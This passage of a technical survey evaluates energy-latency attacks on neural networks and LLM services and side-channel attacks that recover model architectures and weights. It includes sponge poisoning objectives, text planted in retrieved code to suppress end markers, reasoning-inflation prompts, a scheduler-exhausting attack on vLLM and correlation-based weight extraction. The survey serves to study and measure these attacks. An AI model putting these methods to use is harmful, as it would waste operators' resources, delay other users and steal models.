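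They gave no GPU figure because the readings had a standard deviation of more than 15%. More runs could help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, with noise of standard deviation σ, an evaluator needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ δ)²

runs of each type. With 15% noise, that means about 390 runs to detect a 3% difference and 1,570 to detect 1.5%. This assumes that the noise is random, so the evaluator still has to shuffle the images.

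According to Gu and colleagues, a later study found an increase of at most about 3% on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results.

### Uniform images

An attacker can raise activation density without a long search. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that the images with the highest activation density mostly had flat areas of a single colour, and worked out why.

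A convolution layer detects small patterns such as edges. A flat image contains almost none, so the layer's outputs are all close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts these outputs, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each channel therefore has a threshold, and only outputs above it stay nonzero. In common networks, this threshold is more often negative than positive.

Suppose the threshold is −0.2. A flat image might give values between −0.1 and 0.1, and ReLU would set none of them to zero. A detailed photograph might give values spread evenly between −3 and 3, and ReLU would set about 47% of them to zero.

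Müller and Quiring generated images in which all pixels were close to one shade. On ResNet-18, these images gave an activation density of 0.710 after ReLU layers, compared with 0.592 for ordinary photographs and 0.672 for the gradient search. The older methods did slightly better on some other networks, but they took between 23 and 136 minutes per image, while generating a uniform image took almost no time. Picking the densest photographs from a collection also worked well.

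Müller and Quiring measured activation density but not energy. Their uniform images would raise energy use by about 4%, based on scaling the simulator results for ResNet-18. The finding matters more for choosing a baseline, because a camera that often sees clear sky or a blank wall will produce dense activations without any attacker. The ordinary images in a test should therefore resemble what the device normally sees.

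### Sponge poisoning

Sponge poisoning changes the network instead of the input. The attacker interferes with training so that the trained network produces dense activations for every image. An attacker could do this if a company outsources training or if many participants train a model together.

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, changed the quantity that training minimises:

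prediction error − λ × Σ a² ÷ (a² + σ)

The sum runs over all activations a, λ sets the strength of the attack, and σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0.001 adds about 0.01 to the sum, one of 0.1 adds 0.99, and one of 10 adds almost exactly 1. The sum therefore approximates the number of active values. Making a zero active increases it substantially, while enlarging a value that is already active barely changes it. Cinà and colleagues also tried the older gradient objective in training, which rewards the total size of the activations, and found that it mostly lowered simulated energy.

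They poisoned two networks on three image collections, altering 5 or 15% of the training updates. The largest effect came from VGG16, a large classifier, trained on photographs of faces. Its energy ratio rose from 0.627 to 0.984, which makes its simulated energy

0.984 ÷ 0.627 = 1.57

times as high. Accuracy rose slightly, from 77.1 to 79.7%, so a customer who tested only accuracy would accept the network. In the other cases, the stronger version of the attack raised energy by 22 to 46%. All these figures come from Shumailov and colleagues' simulator.

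An attacker can also alter a network after training. Gu and colleagues describe SkipSponge, which raised energy use by 1.4 to 13.1% by changing a trained network's bias values and needs less than 1% of the training data. Another attack raises energy use only when an image contains a hidden trigger, so a test on clean images would miss it.

### Phones and wearable devices

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tested poisoned networks on phones with two Qualcomm chips, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 and the older Snapdragon 845. They charged each phone fully, switched on flight mode, dimmed the screen and ran a classifier 100 times over a set of 10,000 images. On the newer chip, battery use rose from 16% to as much as 21%. They concluded that modern accelerators are more vulnerable.

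Their own current and voltage readings do not support this. The table shows the results for MobileNetV3, with energy calculated as average power times run time. The last three columns leave out the first ten passes, recorded separately because the phone had not yet heated up.

| Attack strength λ | Battery used | Average power | Run time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16% | 6.32 W | 2,229 s | 14.1 kJ |
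| 1 | 17% | 6.98 W | 2,027 s | 14.1 kJ |
| 10 | 20% | 6.98 W | 1,933 s | 13.5 kJ |
| 20 | 21% | 7.08 W | 2,033 s | 14.4 kJ |

(The paper labels its power column as milliwatts, but the current and voltage beside it show that the unit is microwatts.)

The strongest attack raised energy use by about 2%, and the one at λ = 10 lowered it by 4%. The battery gauge showed a large increase for both. Including the first ten passes barely changes these results. The poisoned networks drew more power but finished sooner. With another network, MobileNetV2, the gauge rose from 16 to 20% while energy use fell by 1%. On the older chip, energy use stayed within 1% of the baseline for both networks.

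The gauge also disagrees with the current readings. Over the whole run without an attack, the readings add up to about 1,040 milliampere-hours, or 23% of the phone's 4,600 milliampere-hour battery, but the gauge showed 16%. Either or both could be wrong, and only an inline meter could confirm the true figure. The paper gives one result per setting, so temperature or charging differences between runs could explain changes of a few per cent.

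Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, studied small networks that recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. They wanted to know how poisoning would affect wearable devices, but ran their tests on a desktop computer with an RTX 4070 Ti SUPER GPU and estimated energy use with the software package CodeCarbon. Energy and run time generally rose with the share of poisoned training data, but some readings were so close to zero that they appeared as zero on the graphs. Hasan and colleagues suspected that these readings fell below the tool's precision. Repeating each prediction for several seconds would have avoided the zeros, though measurements on a desktop GPU would still be a poor guide to a watch's battery life.

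### Spiking networks

A spiking neural network passes information as brief on-or-off signals called spikes. On a chip designed for such networks, a neuron that does not spike causes almost no work, so energy use should track activity more closely than in an ordinary network.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, attacked three spiking networks and counted synaptic operations (one spike crossing one connection). One attack calculated a separate change for each input, while the other applied one fixed pattern to all inputs, which an attacker might do by placing a light in a camera's field of view.

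| Task | Operations, custom change | Predictions unchanged | Operations, fixed pattern | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50× | 99.5% | 1.19× | 91% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61× | 99.9% | 1.24× | 73% |
| Hand gestures | 2.60× | 98.5% | 1.09× | 89% |

The custom attack on gestures took about four minutes on an A100 for a 1.45-second recording, so it is not practical on a live camera. The fixed pattern takes about a minute to prepare and can then be reused indefinitely, but it has a much smaller effect and causes more visible mistakes.

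To estimate energy, Raptis and Stratigopoulos multiplied the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, a published figure for Intel's Loihi research chip. The custom attack raised the energy per gesture from 8.98 to 22.22 millijoules. The fixed pattern added 0.81 millijoules, or 25.5 kilojoules a year at one prediction per second, which the phone in the previous test used in a little over an hour.

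They took no measurements on the chip, and their estimate leaves out static power and the energy needed to update each neuron's internal state. These could reduce the relative effect considerably. If they came to 30 milliwatts, they would add 43.5 millijoules over a 1.45-second gesture, and the custom attack would raise energy by a factor of

(22.22 + 43.5) ÷ (8.98 + 43.5) ≈ 1.25

instead of about 2.5.

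### From activation density to joules

The simulator predicted the rise in energy for the WMT16 translation model fairly well. This is weak evidence of its accuracy for density attacks, because any instrument that counts operations will register a much longer output. A density attack removes the savings from skipping zeros, but an ordinary dense GPU has no such savings, so its energy ratio is 1 even before the attack. If VGG16 would use 100 millijoules without skipping, the simulator gives 62.7 for the clean network and 98.4 for the poisoned one on a chip that skips zeros, an increase of 57%. On a chip that does not skip zeros, it gives 100 for both.

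Zeros can still lower power on a dense GPU, probably by reducing bit flips, but Gregersen and colleagues showed with sorted matrices that density does not reliably predict this effect. The effect of uniform images is especially uncertain because they leave fewer zeros, which should raise power, but also make neighbouring activations more alike, which should lower it. The 1.5% increase on the CPU may also come from bit flips, though Shumailov and colleagues did not test this.

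To test whether a device skips zeros, an evaluator can lock its clock frequency and multiply matrices of the same size with 0, 50 and 90% zeros in random positions. If run time falls as zeros increase, the device is skipping work. If only energy falls, the device may be switching off multipliers that receive a zero, or there may be fewer bit flips. The evaluator should then repeat the test on the real network with its normal software, because a chip may skip zeros only in certain layers or number formats. Some hardware benefits only from zero weights, which an input cannot change.

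The last step is to measure the whole device, because the accelerator uses only part of its energy. If the accelerator's dynamic energy is 40% of the device's total, a 57% rise in that energy shortens battery life by about 19%, and a 3% rise shortens it by about 1%.

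## Measuring attacks that inflate the cost of language model services

Sponge examples raised a translation model's energy use 41-fold by making its output longer. Services built on large language models are more vulnerable to such attacks because they allow answers of thousands of tokens, and some models also write long reasoning before they answer. Researchers have published many attacks of this kind since 2025, but few measured energy use and few tested a busy server.

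### How cost grows with length

At each decode step, the GPU adds one token to every answer in the batch. To do this, it reads the model's weights and the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the model does not have to process them again. All requests in the batch share the same read of the weights, but each request requires its own cache reads. Larger batches therefore lower the cost per token, while longer prompts and answers raise it.

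Measurements from August 2026 in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* are detailed enough to build a cost formula. In one test, an H200 ran Llama-3.1 8B on 16 requests at a time, each with a 2,048-token prompt. One-token answers took 1,028 joules for the whole batch, and 512-token answers took 11,455. Each of the 511 extra steps therefore used

(11,455 − 1,028) ÷ 511 = 20.4 J,

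or 1.28 joules per request. Subtracting one step from the first figure leaves about 1,008 joules for prefill and set-up, or 63 per request. A request with N output tokens then uses

E = 63 + 1.28 × N joules.

For ten-token answers, the formula gives 1,213 joules for the batch. The measured figure was 1,214.

If an attack lengthens a normal 100-token answer to 500 tokens, the energy rises from 191 to 703 joules, a factor of 3.7. Energy per output token falls from 1.91 to 1.41 joules because the fixed 63 joules are spread over more tokens. An operator who tracked only joules per token would think the service had become more efficient. Power readings would not help either, because longer answers can draw less power. With four requests at a time, the same model drew about 559 watts for one-token answers and 273 watts for 128-token answers.

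The formula fails for much longer answers because the cache keeps growing. With 512-token prompts, energy per token rose from 0.55 joules for 128-token answers to 2.36 joules for 8,192-token answers, so 64 times as many tokens took about 275 times as much energy.

A second formula covers both cases. With 16 requests, a step took about 9.7 joules after 512-token prompts and 20.4 after 2,048-token prompts. Over a 512-token answer, the cache held an average of 12,288 tokens in the first case and 36,864 in the second, counting all 16 requests. Dividing the extra energy by the extra tokens gives 0.00044 joules per cached token, which leaves 4.3 joules that do not depend on the cache:

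energy per step = 4.3 + 0.00044 × T joules,

where T is the total number of tokens in the cache. For 4,096- and 8,192-token answers, this predicts 1.40 and 2.30 joules per token, close to the measured 1.39 and 2.36.

The constants hold only for this model and GPU running PyTorch with its standard attention code. FlashAttention-2, a more efficient attention routine, cut energy per token by 52% in a similar test of a 3B model on an H100. A production server will probably have a smaller cache term, so evaluators need to fit the formula to their own system.

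### Attacks on reasoning

Most attacks try to delay the end marker. Reasoning models are an obvious target because they may work on a problem for thousands of tokens before they answer. But long reasoning can also improve accuracy. In the August 2026 measurements, raising Qwen3-8B's reasoning cap from 64 to 1,024 tokens multiplied its energy per maths problem by 7.4 on an H100 and raised its accuracy from 26% to 69%. Measuring an attack's effect therefore requires a baseline of ordinary problems that are equally hard.

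OverThink (2025) adds decoy tasks to a prompt so that the model spends reasoning tokens on them. Wang, Cao and colleagues point out in *Inducing Overthink* (2026) that people have to write these decoys by hand, and they automate the process with a hierarchical genetic algorithm. Their program splits maths problems into premises and questions and mixes the parts, which often makes a problem inconsistent or impossible. It keeps the versions that produce the longest reasoning and the most signs of hesitation.

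The reported 26.1-fold increase compares the longest single answers from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Average length rose by a factor of 1.3 to 25, depending on the model and the problems. Much of this range comes from differences in how long the answers to the original problems were. On MATH, Qwen3-Thinking averaged 13,007 tokens under attack and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,817. Qwen's increase was only 3.6-fold because it already wrote 3,618 tokens for the original problems, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 355. Answers under attack were 1.3 to 5.4 times as long as answers to problems that simply had a premise removed.

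In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for short prompts that produce long answers. Their program gradually adjusts a 20-token prompt to lengthen the reply, using only the length of each reply as feedback. On four of the eight models tested, a search using 10,000 tokens was enough to produce replies that reached the 4,096-token cap. The prompts transferred poorly to other models, even within the Llama family, but worked better on models fine-tuned with the same data from DeepSeek-R1. The weakness may therefore come more from that training than from a model's architecture.

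### Attacks on code, video and tokenisation

Many coding assistants retrieve existing code and add it to the prompt. *DRAINCODE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants text in that code to make the model less likely to produce the marker that ends its output. On one benchmark, DeepSeekCoder's average output rose from 314 to 1,024 tokens, its run time from 15.3 to 43.0 seconds and its energy use from 3,350 to 8,532 joules. Tokens rose 3.3-fold but energy only 2.5-fold, so the token count would have overstated the increase in energy use. The output reached the 1,024-token cap, so a higher cap might have given a larger increase. The share of tasks solved fell only from 33.1% to 31.9%, which would make the attack hard to notice.

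The paper's headline figure, a 49% increase in energy, is the smallest of its eight results. The largest, a 16-fold increase, was for a model whose normal answers averaged only 37 tokens.

An earlier attack, Verbose Images, alters a picture's pixels so that a model describes it at length. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *VIDDoS* that this attack barely worked on video, probably because video models blend information from many frames. They instead put the same small patch in the corner of every frame. On driving videos, this raised one model's output from 2 to 411 tokens (about 205-fold) and its response time from 0.38 to 11.47 seconds (30-fold). The model was answering yes-or-no questions, so almost any full sentence would have been a large relative increase in output. On general questions, which the same model normally answered in 31 tokens, output rose about 15-fold.

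The paper also reports a latency increase of "more than 15×", which seems to be the increase in seconds mislabeled as a multiple. Response time in that case rose by 15.4 seconds, from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, making it about 97 times as long.

FragToken makes a model use more tokens for the same text by spelling out common words in several shorter pieces. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to use the shorter pieces more often, which roughly doubled the number of tokens per answer. In a test on vLLM, one tampered model produced 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, while the text users saw was 10% shorter. The attacker has to supply the model, for example as a contractor who fine-tunes it.

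| Attack | Models | Baselines | Cap on output tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkTrap | 8 commercial and open models | Hard questions, requests for detail, two older search methods | 4,096 | Tokens; delay and memory on the researchers' own servers |
| Hierarchical genetic attack | 4 reasoning models | Original problems, problems with a missing premise | – | Tokens |
| DrainCode | 4 open models | No attack, a plain request for long code, an older search method | 1,024 | Tokens, seconds, joules |
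| VidDoS | 3 open video models | Clean video, random noise, two image attacks | 512 | Tokens, seconds |
| FragToken | 4 open models | Untampered model, seven other attacks | 2,048 in the vLLM test | Tokens, seconds |

### What changes on a shared server

DrainCode's energy figures work out to about 8 joules per token, which suggests that the GPU was handling one request at a time. Such tests are weak evidence about a service that batches requests from many users. In a fixed batch, every user waits for the longest answer to finish. Modern servers instead use continuous batching, which re-forms the batch after every token so a new request can replace a finished one.

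*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, February 2026) tested latency attacks on vLLM with up to 16 requests in a batch. Even when 50 to 75% of the requests were malicious, other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token. A long answer occupies one of the 16 places, while new requests keep replacing finished ones in the other 15. As long as the server has spare places and memory, the length of the attacker's answer hardly affects how long others wait to start. Later tokens came about 7% more slowly because the GPU had more cache to read.

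The paper calls the earlier attacks "largely ineffective", but its results support this only while the server has free memory. Once the KV cache is full, the server has to delay new requests or interrupt running ones, whose caches it must later reload or recompute. The paper's attack, Fill and Squeeze, targets this scheduling step by filling the cache with long answers, then sending just enough short requests to keep the server interrupting and restarting its work. The table gives ordinary users' average wait for the first token, in seconds.

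| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

Engorgio never forced an interruption and had no clear effect on waiting times. LoopLLM and ExtendAttack forced interruptions and caused delays, and on the DeepSeek model ExtendAttack did more harm than the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze. Targeting the scheduler was still usually more effective, and it often cost less in tokens, at 42 to 95 cents per run.

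These results come from a single GPU with vLLM's default settings, which serve requests in order of arrival and set no memory quota per customer. Spreading the model over eight GPUs added enough memory to make the attack ineffective.

The server failure in ThinkTrap also depended on scarce memory. The test used four RTX 2080 Ti consumer cards and the Transformers library, which is not built for heavy traffic. Each attack prompt took around four minutes to process, so sending ten a minute kept about 40 running at once. The server ran out of memory after 80 prompts. In a second test, which ran a 70B model on data-centre processors, the service stayed up once the scheduler switched between requests after a fixed number of tokens.

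Ordinary traffic also dilutes an attack's effect on total cost. If a share s of requests is malicious and each costs k times as much as a normal one, average cost rises by a factor of

1 + s × (k − 1).

LoopLLM raised output 2.84-fold in FragToken's comparison. When 10% of requests are malicious, the formula gives an overall factor of 1.18, and the measured factor was 1.17. Benign requests don't dilute FragToken's effect in this way because it affects every request.

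Testing with one request at a time is realistic for a system with only one user, such as a car's video model. The model may have to finish one answer before it starts the next, so delays accumulate. If a request arrives every 5 seconds and each takes 15.6 seconds to process, the first three answers are ready 15.6, 26.2 and 36.8 seconds after their requests arrive.

### Attributing energy to one request

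Continuous batching protects other users from longer waits, but the operator still pays for the extra tokens. The amount of energy attributed to the attacker depends on the attribution method.

The August 2026 study divides the batch's energy equally, which is reasonable when all the requests are the same length. With 512-token prompts, a step for one request took about 4.8 joules and a step for 16 took 9.7. Three figures for the energy of one token are therefore defensible:

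- 4.8 joules if the request runs alone;
- 9.7 ÷ 16 = 0.61 joules as an equal share of a full batch;
- (9.7 − 4.8) ÷ 15 = 0.33 joules as the average extra energy for each request added to a running batch.

A long answer thus adds more energy on a quiet server than on a busy one, although it harms other users more when the server is busy. Part of the 4.8 joules is energy that a GPU with a loaded model would use anyway. For lone requests with ten-token answers, this baseline energy made up a median of 79% of the total.

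An equal split becomes misleading when lengths differ. Suppose 15 ordinary requests have 600 tokens each in the cache and an attacker's has 8,000. The cache holds 17,000 tokens in total, so by the second formula a step takes 4.3 + 7.5 = 11.8 joules. An equal split gives every request 0.74 joules. It is fairer to divide the 4.3 joules equally and the rest by cache size:

share of one request = 4.3 ÷ n + 0.00044 × c joules,

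where n is the number of requests in the step and c is the number of tokens that this request has in the cache. Each ordinary request then gets 0.53 joules and the attacker's gets 3.8, five times as much as under the equal split. Adding up a request's shares over all its steps, plus its prefill, gives its total energy.

NVML's energy counter updates too slowly to check this split at each step. A step takes roughly 35 milliseconds on the vLLM server described above, so about three steps pass between updates. Many servers also process pieces of new prompts in the same step as other users' output, which makes prefill hard to separate. An evaluator therefore has to fit the constants to long runs with different batch sizes and prompt lengths.

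A simpler way to measure an attack is to replay the same ordinary traffic with and without it, let every request finish, and divide the difference in energy by the number of attack requests. This avoids splitting each batch's energy among its requests. It also counts the energy the server spends restarting interrupted work, which any formula based on output length would miss.

### What an evaluation should report

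Gu and colleagues argue that the size of a cost increase is not enough to tell whether a system will fail, because failure also depends on how much slack the system has, whether caps limit the increase, whether delays accumulate and whether users share resources. An evaluation therefore needs more than one ratio.

| Quantity | What to report | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Joules | Extra energy per attack request, at low and high load | Assuming that energy is proportional to tokens |
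| Time | Wait for the first token and time per later token | Confusing seconds added with a multiple |
| Tokens | Average, maximum, cap, and share of answers that reached the cap | Quoting only the longest answer, or a ratio to a two-token one |
| Harm to other users | Their average and 99th-percentile waits, and failed requests | Timing only the attacker's own request |
| Attacker's cost | Price of finding the prompts and of sending them, and the access required | Counting only the search |

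Both the average and the 99th percentile matter because a few users may bear most of the delay. When LoopLLM attacked the DeepSeek model, the average wait was 1.07 seconds, but 99% of users waited no more than about 0.56 seconds.

Whether an attack makes sense can depend on what it costs the attacker. Li and colleagues report that searching for a ThinkTrap prompt costs about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1 and 44 cents for an OpenAI model, but the attacker must also pay for every long answer the prompt produces. At 0.6 joules per token, generating a million tokens with an 8B model uses 0.17 kilowatt-hours on the GPU, which costs about 2 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In mid-2025, users paid about 2 cents per million output tokens for such a model and $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who pays the higher price probably loses more money than the provider spends on power. Wasting energy is more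 attractive when someone else pays, as with a free service, poisoned code in another company's assistant, or a tampered model that the operator runs for its own customers.

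## Testing what power and electromagnetic traces reveal about a model

The attacks in the last two sections changed an input or a model to increase the resources a machine uses. An attacker can also record a machine's power draw or electromagnetic field to try to learn about the model it runs. The difficulty depends on what the attacker wants to learn. Identifying a model from a short list may take two minutes of coarse telemetry, while recovering a single weight can take millions of traces from a probe next to the chip.

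| Secret | Why the trace depends on it | Access in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Bigger models keep more of the chip busy | Telemetry that other users can read |
| Layers and dimensions | Each layer is a separate burst of work, and its length depends on its size | A sensor on the power cable or a probe at the chip, and a similar device for practice |
| Weights | Each weight changes how many bits flip in a register | A probe at the chip, known inputs, and thousands to millions of traces |
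| Inputs | Input values also flip bits, but each input may occur only once | Power or electromagnetic readings from the accelerator |

### Model family

Energon directly tests what a co-tenant could learn about a model from telemetry. Chaudhuri and colleagues started with small translation models on a laptop GPU. These models have an encoder that reads the whole sentence at once and a decoder that writes the translation word by word. Power rose slightly while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts during decoding. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the steps to the growing text that the decoder must process for each new word. The sensor may also have contributed if it reported a one-second average.

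They then moved to an A40, a data-centre GPU, where bigger models drew more power and heated the card faster. For each model they recorded 100 traces of 120 seconds, letting the card cool to 28°C before each one. At seven readings a second, a trace holds about 840 readings each of power and temperature. They trained a small neural network on 80% of the traces and used it to classify the other 20%. They repeated this with five different splits.

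| | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 4 T5, 2 Meta, 1 Google, 1 MarianMT | 3 Meta, 2 Google, 2 Microsoft, 1 Apple |
| Correct family, best split | 95% | 91.25% |
| Correct family, average of five splits | 89% | 84.75% |
| Always naming the largest family | 50% | 37.5% |

The paper's introduction quotes the best splits, but the averages are better estimates because the best of five is partly luck.

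Within several families, the classifier then identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units within a layer) in every test trace. For the language models, it only had to choose among four known T5 models or between two Meta models, so a Meta model with 18 layers would have been classified as having 12 or 24. Chaudhuri and colleagues also trained nine models with different numbers of layers and heads. Accuracy on these was 96 to 100%, but the classifier's training data included all nine configurations.

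Accuracy would probably be lower in a real cloud. All eight language models are encoder-decoder models for translation or text-to-text tasks, while most language services now run decoder-only chat models. The victim repeated the same work for two minutes, but a real service's power draw rises and falls with its traffic. Chaudhuri and colleagues report no test on a second card, where calibration alone could shift the readings by several per cent.

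Running another workload on the same GPU reduced the classifier's accuracy surprisingly little. It still identified the correct model family 89.25% of the time on average while a matrix multiplication ran alongside. However, the A40 used in these tests does not support MIG, so the results are weak evidence about the partitioned GPUs in the paper's attack scenario.

To test whether the stolen details are useful, Chaudhuri and colleagues also built substitutes for two Google vision models and altered images until the substitutes misread them. The original models misread 83 to 99% of the altered images. It is unclear how much the stolen details helped, because the paper gives no success rate for a substitute with the wrong architecture.

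### Layers and dimensions

Faster sensors can show the layers one by one. A GPU finishes one step of a network, such as a convolution, before it starts the next, and its power draw drops sharply in between. The attack in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* relies on these drops. The researchers placed a magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and trained a classifier on 500 networks to label each reading with the step that was running.

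On a Titan V GPU, the classifier labelled 96.8% of readings correctly, but this figure mostly reflects convolutions, which take the longest and made up about 75% of the readings. The classifier did worse on short steps. For example, it recognised only 51% of the readings from sigmoid functions and 56% of those from tanh functions. It is more informative to count each step once, regardless of how long it takes. The sequence of steps was exactly right for 40 of the 64 test networks. Across all 64, the number of corrections needed averaged about 12% of the number of steps.

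The next task is to find each layer's dimensions. A convolution layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Its settings include the filter size, the stride (how far the filter moves each time) and the padding (the width of the border added to the image). The attack estimates each setting separately and then adjusts the estimates so that neighbouring layers fit together. For a square image, the output width is normally

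output = (input + 2 × padding − filter size) ÷ stride + 1, rounded down.

With an input width of 32, a padding of 1 and a stride of 1, a 3 × 3 filter gives an output width of 32 and a 5 × 5 filter gives 30. If the next layer seems to receive an image 32 pixels wide, only the 3 × 3 filter fits. Even before this adjustment, the estimates for convolution layers were 96 to 97% accurate on average.

The researchers also trained the reconstructed networks on the same images as the originals and found similar accuracy, but this is a loose check. Their copy of AlexNet scored 85.3% and the original scored 81.7%, a gap that an exact copy trained in the same way probably would not have shown.

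Unlike Energon, this attack worked when tested on a second card. A classifier trained on one GTX 1080 correctly labelled 94.5% of the readings from another GTX 1080 in a different computer. The classifier was less accurate when the training and target GPUs came from different generations, and every test used the same software versions on both. The attacker must know the input size to recover the dimensions, and needs a large enough batch (64 to 96 images for big networks) to get a clear signal. The signal depended on the type and size of each operation but not noticeably on the data values, so this sensor would not help recover weights.

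### Architectures on small accelerators

NVIDIA has published the design of a small accelerator called NVDLA, which it also builds into some Jetson boards. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *AI Attacks AI*, ran its smallest version on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire. This version applies eight filters at a time, and the groups are visible in the power trace. A layer with 20 filters produces three blocks of activity, for 8, 8 and 4 filters. A fully connected layer with 500 outputs produces 62 long peaks and a smaller one, because

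62 × 8 + 4 = 500.

Larger filters make each peak wider. More padding lengthens the burst of activity, and a larger stride shortens it.

One inference took half a second. Recording it all at 2 billion samples a second would have produced a billion samples, more than the oscilloscope could store, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the inference and recorded it in pieces. They also filtered out signals below 35 MHz and above 100 MHz to reduce noise from other parts of the chip, which was running Linux at the same time.

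Eight classifiers, trained to identify properties such as filter size and stride, each reached 95 to 100% accuracy on 100 test traces from LeNet, a very small network for reading handwritten digits. The lowest accuracy was for distinguishing two types of pooling layer, where guessing would be right half the time. The tests covered only the first convolution and pooling layers, and each classifier had few options to choose from. The results are good evidence that these properties affect the trace, but weak evidence that an attacker could reconstruct a large unknown network.

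In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked whole networks on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator whose internal design is unpublished. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip in a 10 × 10 grid, and placed an electromagnetic probe where the signal at the chip's 500 MHz clock frequency was strongest.

A layer's trace depends on the size of the data it receives, and therefore on every layer before it. Kurian and colleagues count 5,528 possible configurations for one layer, so a classifier for two layers together would have to distinguish more than 30 million. They avoided this by solving one layer at a time:

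1. Run every possible version of the first layer on the device and record its trace.
2. Keep the version whose trace best matches the target's.
3. Place every possible version of the second layer after it, and repeat until the target's trace ends.

The work now grows only in proportion to the number of layers. At about three hours per layer, the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days, and the 242 layers of EfficientDet-Lite0 would take a month. The attacker must be able to run their own models on the same kind of device.

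Across 18 published models, the method identified 99.91% of the settings correctly. Its mistakes were small, such as 963 outputs instead of 965. But 17 of the 18 models contain layers that combine the outputs of several earlier layers, and the trace does not show which ones. The tests assumed the attacker had guessed these connections correctly. The paper's list of configurations includes only filter counts that are powers of two, but Inception V1, one of the 18 models, has layers with 96 and 192. The search must have covered more options than the list, so three hours per layer is probably too low for some models.

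### How a trace reveals a weight

Weights have a much smaller effect than layers. Changing one does not alter the number of operations, only which bits flip. A neural network calculates each output as a running sum and adds one product at a time:

new sum = old sum + weight × input

An attacker who knows the old sum and the input can apply correlation analysis to the bits that flip when the new sum replaces the old one in a register. Suppose the old sum is 20 and the inputs in four runs are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

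| Input | Bits flipped if the weight is 2 | If it is 3 | If it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the true weight is 3, the power at that moment should be low, high, low, high. Only the guess of 3 predicts this pattern. Once the attacker knows this weight, they can calculate the new sum and use it as the old sum when they attack the next weight.

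The attacker must also know the order in which the software adds the products and exactly when it makes each addition. They can work this out on a second device of the same type, where they choose the weights themselves.

### From ordinary cores to Tensor Cores

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked the ordinary cores of two small Jetson computers. They removed the heat sinks and placed a probe among the capacitors beside the chip. They saw signs of leakage only when they sampled at least 5 billion times a second.

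*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), by a team with several of the same members, attacked the Tensor Cores, which do most of the computation in large models. The team used infrared images of the chip to find the streaming multiprocessors and placed the probe above a subdivision of one of them.

| | BarraCUDA on Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA on Jetson Orin Nano | Kraken on Jetson Orin Nano |
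|---|---|---|---|
| Units attacked | Ordinary cores | Ordinary cores | Tensor Cores |
| Network | Version of EfficientNet-B0 | Version of EfficientNet-B0 | Two-layer test network |
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 | 288 |
| Traces per weight | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both) |

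An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, but one instruction on the Orin Nano often multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the products to the sum. The attacker then has to guess all four weights together, from about 4.3 billion (256⁴) combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero reduces this to 256. The attacker can do this easily in the first layer, where they supply the inputs, but it is much harder in later layers, whose inputs come from the previous layer. BarraCUDA therefore stopped after the first layer on this board.

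Tensor Cores create a different problem because they do more work at once. In Kraken's test, one instruction multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs and updated 16 sums. If each sum contributes equally and independently to the power, a prediction based on only one of them has a correlation

1 ÷ √16 = 1/4

as large as a prediction based on all 16, so it would take about 16 times as many traces. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues added up the predicted bit flips for all 16 sums.

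Kraken contrasts its 100,000 traces with the "millions" needed in BarraCUDA. For 8-bit weights on the same type of board, however, BarraCUDA needed 300,000 on average, so the reduction is at most threefold. Kraken's target was probably harder to attack, since it did more work in parallel and ran at a higher clock frequency (920 MHz instead of 625 MHz).

A bigger reduction in the number of traces may come from using each one more than once. A convolution layer applies the same weight to different parts of an image at different times. Horvath and colleagues combined measurements from three of these times and recovered one weight after just over 10,000 traces.

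### Emissions at a distance

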